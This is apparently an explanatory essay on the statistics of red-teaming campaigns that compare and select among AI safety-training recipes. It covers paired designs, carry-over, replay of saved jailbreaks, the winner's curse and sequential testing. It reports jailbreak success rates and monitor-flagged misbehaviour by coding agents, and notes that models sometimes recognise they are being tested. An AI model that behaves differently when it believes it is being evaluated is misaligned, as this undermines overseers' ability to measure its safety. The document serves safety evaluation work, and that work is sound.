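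Researchers use such models when observations come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, uses one to separate differences between scientific papers from differences between review comments on the same paper. But with few groups, the model may estimate zero variation between them even when they differ. It then treats conversations as independent, and its intervals become too narrow again.

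If few attacks on D succeed, a mixed model also cannot be used to determine whether D is safe or the team attacking it was weak. Assigning people to teams at random prevents deliberate or systematic imbalance, though chance differences remain. A warm-up test can help adjust for them. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) adjusted for individual skill using scores from two puzzles that its 66 participants solved before the main experiment. Similarly, every red-teamer could start by attacking the same older model. If their results explained half of the variation between people, ρ would fall to about 0.025, and 1,000 conversations would be worth about 450 independent ones instead of 290.

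### The average attacker or the best one?

All these methods estimate how often the average red-teamer succeeds. A developer might care more about the best red-teamer, since one skilled attacker can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others.

Which red-teamers a study counts can reverse its conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares participants in a red-teaming competition with an automated attack on 29 combinations of models, defenses and tasks. For every combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. But only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack. According to the paper, the average participant in an open competition can be a misleadingly weak attacker, and people put more effort into some combinations than others.

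The average success rate is a reasonable guide to harms that many ordinary users might cause, provided the red-teamers resemble those users. For rare but catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, the best attacker's results are a better guide.

The best result from a small team varies a lot from team to team. Suppose that one expert in 20 is exceptional. A team of 20 then has a 64% chance of including at least one exceptional attacker. With two separate teams of 20, there is a 46% chance that one team has an exceptional attacker and the other does not. In that case, a difference between the teams' best results would reflect who was hired more than any difference between the recipes.

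Luck also makes the top scorer look better than she is. If all 20 red-teamers had the same 1% chance of success against D in each conversation, the highest scorer would have at least two successes in 50 conversations, an observed rate of 4% or more, about 85% of the time. The highest score tends to rise with the size of the team, so a recipe tested by more red-teamers would look less safe.

A better approach is to select strong attackers before the campaign, using their results against a different model, and then average their success rates on the finalists. This keeps lucky results against the finalists from affecting which attackers are chosen. It also raises the success rates, so the comparison may need fewer conversations.

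One comparison suggests that stronger attackers often find the same weak points as weaker ones. In the test by Timm and colleagues, the expert's attacks had a higher average success rate than the random combinations against every model. Across five kinds of harm and two poorly protected models, the ten success rates ranked in nearly the same order for both sets of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. The expert's advantage was typically largest where the safeguards were already weakest, which would make large differences between models easier to detect. But recipes as similar as C and D may have different weak points, and their order could reverse with stronger attackers.

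## How much does it help to have the same people attack every recipe?

With a separate team for each recipe, the developer needs 80 red-teamers, and a difference between teams can look like a difference between recipes. In the original plan, the same 20 people attack A, B, C and D. A strong red-teamer then adds successes on all four recipes, so comparing each person's results across recipes removes much of the effect of differences in skill. Statisticians call this a paired design. If each person attacks the recipes one after another, it is also a crossover design, like a drug trial in which every patient takes both drugs in turn.

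### What each kind of pairing removes

A developer can pair attacks by person, by goal or by exact attack.

| What the recipes share | Variation that cancels | Variation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The red-teamer | General skill and effort | Luck, differences between goals, and how well each person's methods suit each recipe |
| The goal | How hard the goal is in general | Luck, differences in skill, and how well each recipe resists that particular goal |
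| The exact attack | The general quality of the attack, including the skill behind it and the difficulty of its goal | Randomness in the answers, and how well the attack suits each recipe |

OpenAI paired by goal in one of its GPT-5 campaigns on biological weapons. Each red-teamer worked with only one model, either GPT-5-thinking or its predecessor o3, and tried to get the highest possible score on ten grading rubrics. Using the same rubrics for both models cancels differences in rubric difficulty but not differences in red-teamer skill. If the stronger red-teamers happened to work with o3, it would look less safe than it was. The scores were similar, with o3 often disclosing slightly more.

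Prewritten attacks, like those Timm and colleagues used, do not change with the model's replies, so they are easy to match exactly across recipes. Human experts adapt to each reply, so their attacks on two recipes soon diverge, and it is usually easier to pair by person than by attack.

### Twenty people instead of eighty

A red-teamer's true success rate on a recipe depends on how weak the recipe is, how skilled she is in general, and how well her methods suit that recipe. Statisticians call the last of these the person-by-recipe interaction. Subtracting her rate on D from her rate on A cancels her general skill, but the interaction remains because it differs between the two recipes. If k people each hold m conversations with each recipe, and the variances are the same for both recipes, the average difference has variance

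2 × (interaction variance) / k + 2 × (luck variance) / (k × m)

Using a separate team of k people for each recipe would add 2 × (skill variance) / k to the variance of the difference between two recipes' average results. Adding people to each team shrinks both this term and the variance from luck, while running longer campaigns without adding people shrinks only the variance from luck.

The benefit of pairing therefore depends on whether the people who do well against A also do well against D. With separate teams and an intra-class correlation of 0.05, the power to separate A and D was 17%. With the same 20 people attacking both, it is roughly as follows:

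| Correlation between people's true success rates on A and on D | Power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 42% |

In the last row, pairing recovers nearly all of the 45% power that 1,000 independent conversations per recipe would give. In the first row, pairing adds no power, but the developer still needs 20 people instead of 80.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5. If the 20 people hold ten times as many conversations, the power rises from 23% to 34%, and even unlimited conversations would raise it only to about 36%. If the developer instead spread the original 1,000 conversations per recipe over 80 people, with each person holding 12 or 13 with every recipe, the power would be 37%.

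Evidence on the size of the interaction is indirect. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their competition into 27 strategies. The strategy with the highest success rate overall also worked well against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and open-weight models, which suggests that some skill is general. But the open-weight models were especially vulnerable to strategies that were not among the best overall. Four recipes from one developer probably have more in common than models from different companies, so the correlation may be fairly high. The developer can estimate it from earlier campaigns in which the same people attacked several versions of a model.

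The analysis also has to use the pairing, because treating the two sets of results as if they came from different people would lose the benefit. The simplest method is to calculate the difference between the two recipes for each person and apply a t-test to the 20 differences.

### When one attack breaks two recipes

Pairing by exact attack can save more. Give each attack a score of 1 if it breaks only the first recipe, −1 if it breaks only the second, and 0 if it breaks both or neither. The average score is the gap between the two success rates, p1 − p2. The average squared score is u, the share of attacks that break exactly one recipe. The variance of the score is therefore u − (p1 − p2)², and the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

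n ≈ 7.85 × [u − (p1 − p2)²] / (p1 − p2)²

If s is the share of attacks that break both recipes, then u = p1 + p2 − 2s. Attacks succeed 2% of the time on A and 1% of the time on D. If successes on the two recipes are unrelated, s is 2% × 1% = 0.02%, and the formula gives about 2,300 pairs, the same as the number of attacks per recipe in an unpaired study. If half of the attacks that break D also break A, s is 0.5%, u falls to 2%, and the study needs about 1,560 pairs. If every attack that breaks D also breaks A, it needs about 780.

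| Share of D's successful attacks that also break the other recipe | Pairs needed for A and D | Pairs needed for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 2,300 | 42,700 |
| Half | 1,560 | 23,500 |
| Nine-tenths | 930 | 7,800 |
| All | 780 | 3,900 |

The potential saving is largest for close recipes. If C has all of D's weaknesses and a few more, the comparison depends only on those few, and attacks that break both recipes no longer add noise. With 780 pairs for A and D in the bottom row, about eight attacks would break only A and none would break only D. That is just enough, because a two-sided test needs at least six attacks that break only one recipe, even when they all break the same one.

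When successes are rare, however, an attack that breaks one recipe often fails on the other, even if both have the same weaknesses. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of breaking each recipe on any try. One try on each breaks both only 1% of the time, so only a tenth of the successes on one recipe coincide with a success on the other. At success rates of 1% or 2%, nearly every pair consists of two failed attacks, and if the few successes come from different attacks, there is almost no shared variation for pairing to remove.

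When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. If the repeat success rate for the finalists were 50%, even two identical recipes would share only half of their successful attacks, and the lower rows of the table would be unattainable with a single try of each attack on each recipe. Repeating each attack several times on both recipes would help, because the average result depends less on luck.

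### Twenty-five experts and two anonymous models

The GPT-5 red-teaming campaign on violent attack planning combined all three kinds of pairing, since each of the 25 experts saw answers from GPT-5-thinking and o3 in parallel, with the models' names hidden. The experts chose their own topics, compared the answers throughout each conversation, and gave a detailed assessment at the end. OpenAI had used the same kind of interface in late 2024 to compare GPT-4o with o1.

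GPT-5-thinking won 65.1% of the ratings, and the 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5% implies a standard error of about 0.71 percentage points. The standard error for n independent ratings would be √(0.651 × 0.349 / n), so the interval corresponds to n ≈ 4,450, or about 178 independent ratings per expert.

But 178 ratings by one person are not independent. Some experts may consistently prefer a flat refusal, and others a careful partial answer. OpenAI normalized the ratings by conversation and user, which may stop the most active experts from dominating the average, but 25 experts still provide less information than 4,450 people giving one rating each. If ρ, the correlation between two ratings by the same expert, is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 177 × 0.05 = 9.85. The interval becomes about three times as wide, from roughly 61% to 69%.

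This correlation doesn't change the verdict, because it would have to be about 0.6 before the interval included 50%. It would matter for a result of 52%, whose interval would exclude 50% if the ratings were independent but would run from about 47% to 57% with ρ = 0.05. Finalists that have passed the same tests are more likely to produce a result near 52% than one near 65%.

OpenAI's other blind comparison, a campaign on biological weapons, had a less clear result. People who held or were pursuing PhDs rated GPT-5-thinking as safer 60.0% of the time, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%. Only about 200 independent ratings would give an interval that wide. If ten people had instead given 20 ratings each, with the same ρ of 0.05, the interval would reach down to about 50%. Some of the testing also used earlier versions of GPT-5-thinking than the one OpenAI released.

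OpenAI describes the effect in the violent-attack campaign as large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, with 0.2 conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But this figure compares 65.1% with 34.9%, two shares that have to add up to 100%, and comparing 65.1% with an even split gives an h of 0.31.

More fundamentally, relative ratings do not measure how often either model fails seriously. An expert can rate one answer as safer when both are harmless, or when both are dangerous. OpenAI attributes the result mainly to the amount of detail in the answers and to GPT-5's training in giving safe partial help. If A and D face the same 1,000 attacks, at most about 30 will break at least one of them. The remaining 970 or more comparisons are between two acceptable answers, and they would largely determine which recipe wins. A recipe could win 60%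 of all comparisons by being a little vaguer and still give twice as many dangerous answers as its rival.

Relative ratings provide some information from every conversation, even if neither model gives a seriously harmful answer, so a developer could collect them as a secondary measure. But the experts should also judge each answer separately against a fixed standard of serious harm, and the ranking should depend on those judgments.

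### Identical inputs in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports much larger comparisons in which models received exactly the same inputs. The inputs came from ordinary coding work rather than attacks, but the statistical problem is the same. Researchers cut off recorded sessions of coding agents inside the company at fixed points, then had GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, each continue from those points. An AI monitor graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The rate of severity 3 misbehavior was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached severity 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more in several categories, nearly always at low severity.

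OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison between two smaller models on 50,319 tasks. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Sol at severity 3 or higher on 42 tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 66. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks were flagged for both models. If there were none, a coin-toss test on the 108 flags gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. If there were 21, the test compares the remaining 21 flags for GPT-6 Sol with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the p-value is about 0.005. Developers should therefore publish the number of tasks on which both models were flagged along with the totals.

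Giving two models the same inputs does not guarantee the same conditions, because one may recognize more often that it is being tested. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of this on 4.76% of the tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained GPT-6 Sol's 36% reduction in serious flags by looking only at tasks where its analysis found no such signs for either model or for GPT-6 Astra. The reduction on those tasks was about 37%.

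### What attackers learn along the way

A red-teamer who has attacked A in 50 conversations may be better practiced, or more tired, when she starts on D. This effect of one stage of a crossover study on the next is called carry-over. Drug researchers can often avoid it by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but a red-teamer cannot forget what she learned from attacking A.

Suppose practice on one recipe raises a person's success rate on the next by half. If everyone attacks A first, the expected rates are 2% for A and 1.5% for D. If everyone attacks D first, they are 3% for A and 1% for D. The order alone changes the gap between the recipes from 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Counterbalancing solves this by having half the people use each order. The average rates are then 2.5% and 1.25%, and A again fails twice as often as D.

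For four recipes, four orders are enough: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each recipe appears once in every position and immediately follows every other recipe once. The developer can randomly assign five of the 20 red-teamers to each order.

Counterbalancing works less well if learning carries over mostly in one direction. Suppose attacks discovered on C help against D, but attacks discovered on D do not help against C. The attack success rate on C is 1.2% in either order. On D, it is 1.0% when D comes first and 1.5% when D comes after C, an average of 1.25%. D looks slightly less safe than C, although it is safer against attackers who have practiced on neither.

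The competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues shows signs of carry-over. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Successes against several of the more vulnerable models began to accumulate faster after a few thousand attempts. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the speedup coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked widely.

People can also learn from each other. In another GPT-5 campaign, 19 red-teamers with biology PhDs shared a chat channel where they built on each other's discoveries. This is a sensible way to find failures, but in a comparison it makes the red-teamers' results less independent, and one person's discovery can change the success rate of whichever recipe the others are attacking that day. During a ranking campaign, red-teamers should work separately and share their findings afterward.

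As well as helping to adjust for skill, a warm-up on an older model reduces carry-over because much of the learning happens before the comparison starts. The developer can also compare the recipes using only the first one each person attacked. Those results contain no carry-over from the other recipes, but with just five people per recipe, the developer can detect only a very large problem.

Blinding keeps expectations about a recipe from affecting how hard people try to break it. The neutral labels should differ from person to person, as they did in the competition, so that red-teamers who talk to each other cannot form a shared opinion of a recipe.

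Showing the attacker two models in parallel, as OpenAI did, means that neither is attacked first. But after the first message, she has two different replies to respond to. If she writes one follow-up for both, she may adapt it mainly to one model and make the other look safer. She could write separate follow-ups, but then the models would no longer receive identical attacks.

### Replaying saved attacks

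Once red-teamers have broken a recipe, the developer can save their attacks and run them on the other recipes with little extra effort. This makes the comparison paired, since every recipe faces the same attacks, but the result depends heavily on where the attacks came from.

Dziemian and colleagues tested this after their competition. They collected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models, except that they skipped the computer-use attacks for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, and only 44 of the collected attacks had originally broken it. These attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken a much weaker model, Qwen3 VL, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models.

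Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation may be that attacks differ mainly in strength and models in resistance. An attack strong enough to break Opus would then usually break a weaker model, while most attacks that break a weak model would fail on Opus. The results fit this pattern fairly well, but 44 attacks are a small sample. Even if the attacks are independent, a 44% success rate in 44 attempts has a 95% interval of about 30% to 58%.

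Replaying attacks in only one direction is misleading. If the developer saves the attacks that broke A and runs them on D, few may succeed, but D could still have weaknesses that nobody looked for while attacking A. Replay can also change a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the live competition, but in the replay its 45% was lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Amazon Nova 1 Premier's 51%. Opus had the lowest rate in both. Most of the saved attacks had originally succeeded against the less robust models.

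Selection adds a second bias, because an attack is saved only after it succeeds at least once, and some of those successes are lucky. Suppose red-teamers try 1,000 attacks once each on a recipe. Ten of them work 90% of the time and the other 990 work 1% of the time. On average, nine of the reliable attacks and about ten of the unreliable ones will succeed. If the developer reruns those 19 on the unchanged recipe, only about 43% will succeed again.

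A developer who compares the original successes on A with a replay on D would therefore see success rates of 100% on A and 43% on D even if the two recipes were identical. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the attacks on A too, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their source models. Rerunning removes the effect of lucky successes, but attacks still have an advantage on the recipe they were designed for. Suppose A and D are equally safe but have different weak points, and attacks succeed 50% of the time on the recipe they were developed on and 20% of the time on the other. Using only attacks from A would make A look two and a half times as vulnerable as D, while using equal numbers from each would give both a success rate of 35%.

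OpenAI warns about this bias in its own results. To test GPT-6 Astra, it used a fixed set of attacks that AI attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. On one set of biology prompts, Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks, GPT-5.5 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected, because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. Astra's training may also have given it an advantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of that training, which implies that the others came from attackers whose methods Astra may have trained against. The gap is so large that Astra is very probably safer, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the models would compare under new attacks.

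OpenAI also tested Astra on 1,810 attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is more useful if neither model was the main target when people developed the attacks.

Saved attacks also become less informative with age. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a test of 995 prompts from human red-teaming conversations, which has results for 81 models and is now saturated. A developer can still use old attacks to check that known weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such checks for Astra, which found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. However, OpenAI's searches for new methods did find more jailbreaks, which it then worked to fix.

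For the four finalists, replay is most useful after the live campaign. The developer can expect 57 successful attacks, and running each one ten times on every recipe takes 2,280 runs. The developer should give equal total weight to the attacks from each recipe, since about twice as many will come from A as from D. The replay should also include a random sample of failed attacks, because some of them may break a different recipe.

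Long conversations are harder to replay, because the attacker's later messages respond to answers that another recipe's model might never have given. The developer can instead keep the whole recorded conversation, including the original model's answers, and have each recipe's model write only the next reply. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took these conversations from sessions with both the older model and a nearly final version of the new one, so that they did not all come from one side of the comparison. The conversations used to compare the finalists should likewise come from all four recipes.

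## What changes when one of several recipes must be chosen?

A paired design compares recipes two at a time, but the developer has four finalists and can release only one. It needs a good chance of picking D or a recipe nearly as safe, but it does not need to prove that D is safer than C.

### Why finalists are close, and why the winner looks too good

The cheaper tests removed the clearly worse recipes, so the finalists have similar true attack success rates. But those tests are noisy, so some finalists passed partly by luck. Suppose a developer tries each candidate on 128 automated attacks, the size of the ReSI test, and keeps only candidates that resist all of them. A recipe that lets through 10% of these attacks will almost never pass. One that lets through 2% will pass 7.5% of the time, and one that lets through 1% will pass 28% of the time. If the developer starts with 40 recipes at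 2% and 10 at 1%, about three of each will pass. All of these finalists will have a measured rate of 0%, although about half let through twice as many attacks as the rest.

Picking the best finalist adds more luck, because the best result in a noisy comparison tends to look better than it really is. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose the true rate of successful attacks was 1% for all four finalists. In 1,000 conversations per recipe, red-teamers would break each one ten times on average, but the lowest of the four counts would average about seven. The developer would then report a rate of about 0.7% for the winner, while a fresh test of the same recipe would average 1%.

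With the true rates of A, B, C and D, the recipe with the fewest successes has an average observed rate of 0.88% and an average true rate of 1.12%. The gap of 0.24 percentage points is the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes it from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. Here regret averages 0.12 points, because the best recipe, D, has a true rate of 1.0%. Correcting the winner's reported rate doesn't reduce regret, since the same recipe is still chosen. It matters, though, if the developer also wants to certify that the winner is safe enough.

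The same thing happens on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot of results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the paper estimates that luck inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and measure its safety with another. The developer could use 800 of its 4,000 conversations on each recipe and save the remaining 800 for the winner. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's rate and lowers the chance of picking D only slightly, from about 60% to 57%.

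Statistical corrections need no new data. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, rank the models again, and record how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. They average these differences, scale the result to the full number of tasks, and subtract it from the leader's score. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers another correction that gives valid confidence intervals for the winner even when the candidates' results are correlated. A red-teaming campaign has only 20 people to resample instead of 500 tasks, so collecting new conversations is probably safer.

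### Choosing is easier than proving

Requiring a significant difference makes sense when there is a default, such as an old drug that doctors will keep using unless a new one proves better. None of the four finalists is a default. Milton and Rizvi point out that testing whether several options are equal is often inadequate if the goal is to find the best one.

If the developer simply picks the recipe with the fewest successes in 1,000 conversations, and breaks ties at random, the probabilities are:

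| Recipe | True success rate | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 1% |
| B | 1.5% | 9% |
| C | 1.2% | 30% |
| D | 1.0% | 60% |

The 60% is the probability of correct selection, meaning the chance that the test picks the truly best recipe. A random pick would be right 25% of the time and have an average true rate of 1.43%, compared with 1.12% for the recipe with the fewest successes. The campaign therefore achieves nearly three-quarters of the improvement over a random pick that perfect knowledge would bring. But it has less than a 7% chance of showing that D is significantly safer than each of the others, because D would have to beat C. A developer that required significance before choosing would nearly always make no decision.

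Testing every pair also produces more false positives. Four recipes make six pairs, and if all four were equally safe, at least one of the six tests would be significant at the 5% level about 20% of the time. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the error rate of a single comparison from the familywise rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the comparisons. The familywise rate matters if the developer wants to publish claims about several recipes, but much less for choosing which one to release.

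These probabilities assume independent conversations and a perfect judge. If a separate team of 20 people attacks each recipe and the intra-class correlation is 0.05, the 1,000 conversations provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the probability of picking D falls to about 45%. Having the same people attack every recipe would recover part of that loss.

### How close is close enough?

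The probability of correct selection depends on true rates that nobody knows, and no sample size can guarantee it if the best two recipes may be arbitrarily close. Bechhofer dealt with this in 1954 by asking the experimenter to name the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. Options within δ of the best fall in the indifference zone, and the experimenter accepts any of them. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, give the number of observations that Bechhofer's method needs for each option:

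n = 2h²σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of one observation, which the method assumes is known and the same for every option. The value of h depends on the number of options and the desired probability of picking the best one. For four options and a probability of 90%, h is about 1.73.

The formula has the same form as the one for comparing two rates, but with h² = 3.0 in place of 7.85, even though it covers four recipes instead of two. If the best recipe has a true rate of about 1%, it gives roughly these numbers:

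| Smallest difference worth detecting | Conversations per recipe for a 90% chance of picking the best |
|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 890 |
| 0.5 points | 3,000 |
| 0.2 points | 16,300 |
| 0.1 points | 62,000 |

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all three other recipes are exactly δ worse than the best. Bechhofer called this the least favorable configuration. If δ is 0.2 points, choosing a recipe takes 16,300 conversations per recipe in this case, compared with 42,700 for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between C and D alone. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) provides separate tables of success rates for two, three, four and ten options.

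Hong and colleagues explain that when several recipes lie within δ of the best, Bechhofer's method still picks one of them with at least the stated probability, although some later methods do not. With its 1,000 conversations, the developer therefore has at least a 90% chance of picking a recipe within one point of the best. Given the actual rates, it has about a 90% chance of picking either C or D, which are 0.2 points apart.

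A developer who doesn't have to name a single winner yet can use subset selection, which keeps a group of recipes that contains the best one with a chosen probability. *On a Class of Decision Procedures for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Seal, 1955) proposed a family of rules for this, and Shanti Gupta developed a widely used one. The simplest form of Gupta's rule keeps every recipe whose count is within a fixed margin of the lowest. For the finalists and a 90% guarantee, the margin is about nine successes. If the counts match their averages of 20, 15, 12 and 10, the developer can drop A but must keep the other three.

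D's count is two below its closest rival's, so with the same margin of nine, D could be worse than the best of the others by at most seven successes in 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. This bound is more useful to developers than a list of non-significant differences because it tells them how much safety they could lose by choosing D.

Xu and colleagues provide a modern version for leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, each of the two tied leaders keeps first place in only about 30% of resamples, and the method puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier. Many of those 13 probably differ in quality, but the benchmark's 500 tasks are too few to rank them.

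### Dropping losers early

So far every recipe has received the same number of attacks. A developer could instead stop attacking a recipe that is clearly losing and redirect the effort to the others. Statisticians have studied such schemes since the 1960s. Paulson's simulations in *Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* indicated substantial savings.

Hoel and Sobel, in *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, examined a rule called play the winner, which keeps testing one option until it fails, then moves to the next. In red-teaming, attackers would stay with a recipe until they broke it. They would need about 500 conversations to break A ten times, 667 for B, 833 for C and 1,000 for D. The total is 3,000 conversations instead of 4,000, and the comparison between C and D is almost as precise.

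Machine-learning researchers call the problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) reviews several methods for solving it. Successive halving tests every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, and repeats. LUCB keeps sampling the current leader and its strongest challenger, which are the hardest two to tell apart.

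Such methods have recently reduced the number of answers or labels that automated tests need. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) combines adaptive testing with predictions of each model's scores on questions it has not yet answered. It corrects the predictions with real answers, so bad predictions do not bias the result. To find the best model 95% of the time, its method needed up to 46% fewer answers than a standard adaptive method. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) instead chooses which answers to have labeled. Its method found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than its strongest competitor, depending on the dataset. Both methods rely on a fixed list of questions, which an expert inventing attacks does not have.

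The savings also come largely from ruling out obviously bad options. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) used recorded results for 395 language models to test how much of the full evaluation their method needed to identify the top three. It needed 6.2% with all 395 models, but 31% with only the 20 best. Finalist recipes are more like those 20 models than the full 395, because the obviously bad recipes are already gone.

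Suppose the developer holds 500 conversations with each finalist, drops the two that attackers broke most often, and divides the other 2,000 conversations between the remaining two. This drops D about 19% of the time. If D and C both survive, each gets 1,500 conversations in total, which makes the final choice more reliable. Overall, the chance of picking D rises from 60% to about 62%. Simulations in *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* fit this modest result. Dropping treatments early helped when at least one was clearly inferior, but when the treatments were similar, it sometimes reduced the share of correct decisions because an unlucky start could eliminate the best one.

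### Stopping when the result looks clear

Dropping a recipe at a planned point is different from watching the counts and stopping when one recipe seems to have won. An ordinary p-value is valid for a single look at a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Each further look adds another chance of getting a significant result by luck. With five equally spaced looks at the 5% level, two identical recipes will appear significantly different about 14% of the time.

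Khosravi and Huo simulated a more extreme case, in which an analyst checked six equally good models 200 times. Two standard methods produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% and 51% of the simulations, although their nominal error rate was 5%. With a single planned check, both error rates stayed below 5%.

One solution is to schedule a few looks and set a stricter threshold for each. With five looks, the statistician Stuart Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 1.6% each time, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential testing to language models and concludes that the savings often outweigh the extra computation.

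Khosravi and Huo's own method lets the developer check the evidence after every result. It measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with $1 and bets half of their wealth on every attack, expecting C to be less safe than D. An attack that breaks only C multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and one that breaks only D halves it. If the attack breaks both or neither, the wealth stays the same. If C is at least as safe as D, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. The developer can therefore stop at $20 and conclude that D is safer.

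This flexibility reduces power somewhat. The gambler needs at least eight attacks that break only C to reach $20, while a one-sided test with a single planned look can reach significance with five. A simple correction for all 12 possible bets among four recipes raises the target to $240, which takes at least 14 such attacks. The full method averages several bet sizes and uses the logical links between comparisons, which can make it more efficient than the simple correction. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation with 200 looks, it made a false claim 1.6% of the time.

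Using earlier results to choose which recipe to attack next can also invalidate an ordinary test. *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) shows that when a medical trial assigns more patients to the treatment that seems better, the usual test can produce too many false positives, even after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

### Attackers who learn

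Adaptive designs usually assume that an option behaves the same way throughout the test. But red-teamers improve with practice, so their success rate against an unchanged recipe can rise from one stage to the next.

Medical trials face a similar problem when the patients who join later differ from the earlier ones. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* reports that comparing a treatment added late with control patients who enrolled before it was added can give wrong answers, especially when changes over time are sudden rather than gradual. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* reports simulations in which matching the number of control patients to the number on the leading treatment preserved the error rate and kept power high, even with such changes.

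Evaluators should compare the finalists only on attacks from the same period. In each stage, every red-teamer should attack every surviving recipe equally often, in a newly counterbalanced order. Play-the-winner allocation breaks this rule because it concentrates attacks on one recipe at a time.

The safest recipe can also change as attackers learn. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) studies options whose average result rises with each trial, but by less each time. The best option can then depend on the total number of trials, and the paper proves that no method can identify it reliably without enough of them. Its options are things like learning algorithms, but a recipe under human attack may behave similarly. Suppose the attack success rate starts at 1% and levels off at 1.5% on one recipe, while on another it starts at 0.5%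 and climbs to 2%. A developer who compares them early will drop the first recipe, even though it would have held up better against persistent attackers.

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee holds only if nobody chooses test items in response to earlier results, but human experts do choose them that way. If a red-teamer discovers a method that works on C and repeats it 30 times, the gambler counts one discovery as 30 pieces of evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on whether AI models understand financial charts, handles dependent results by betting on whole independent blocks. In red-teaming, the natural block is a person, so the gambler would make one bet per red-teamer, on which of two recipes that person broke more often. This gives only 20 bets, and at least eight people's results would have to favor the same recipe. A few planned looks at the results, analyzed by person,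 are probably more practical.

### One recipe can produce different models

Even a perfect test of one model may not accurately measure how good its recipe is. A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, so a developer who follows the same recipe with a different seed gets a somewhat different model.

Several recent papers measure how much safety varies between such runs:

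| Source | Runs compared | Variation in safety |
|---|---|---|
| *DACE* (2026) | Three for each of two safety-training methods | Standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.55 points in attack success rate |
| *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) | Three per method | Standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in attack success rate |
| *Safety for Whom?* (2026) | Two for each of three safety recipes | Differences of up to 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers |
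| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) | Five per setting | Harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case |

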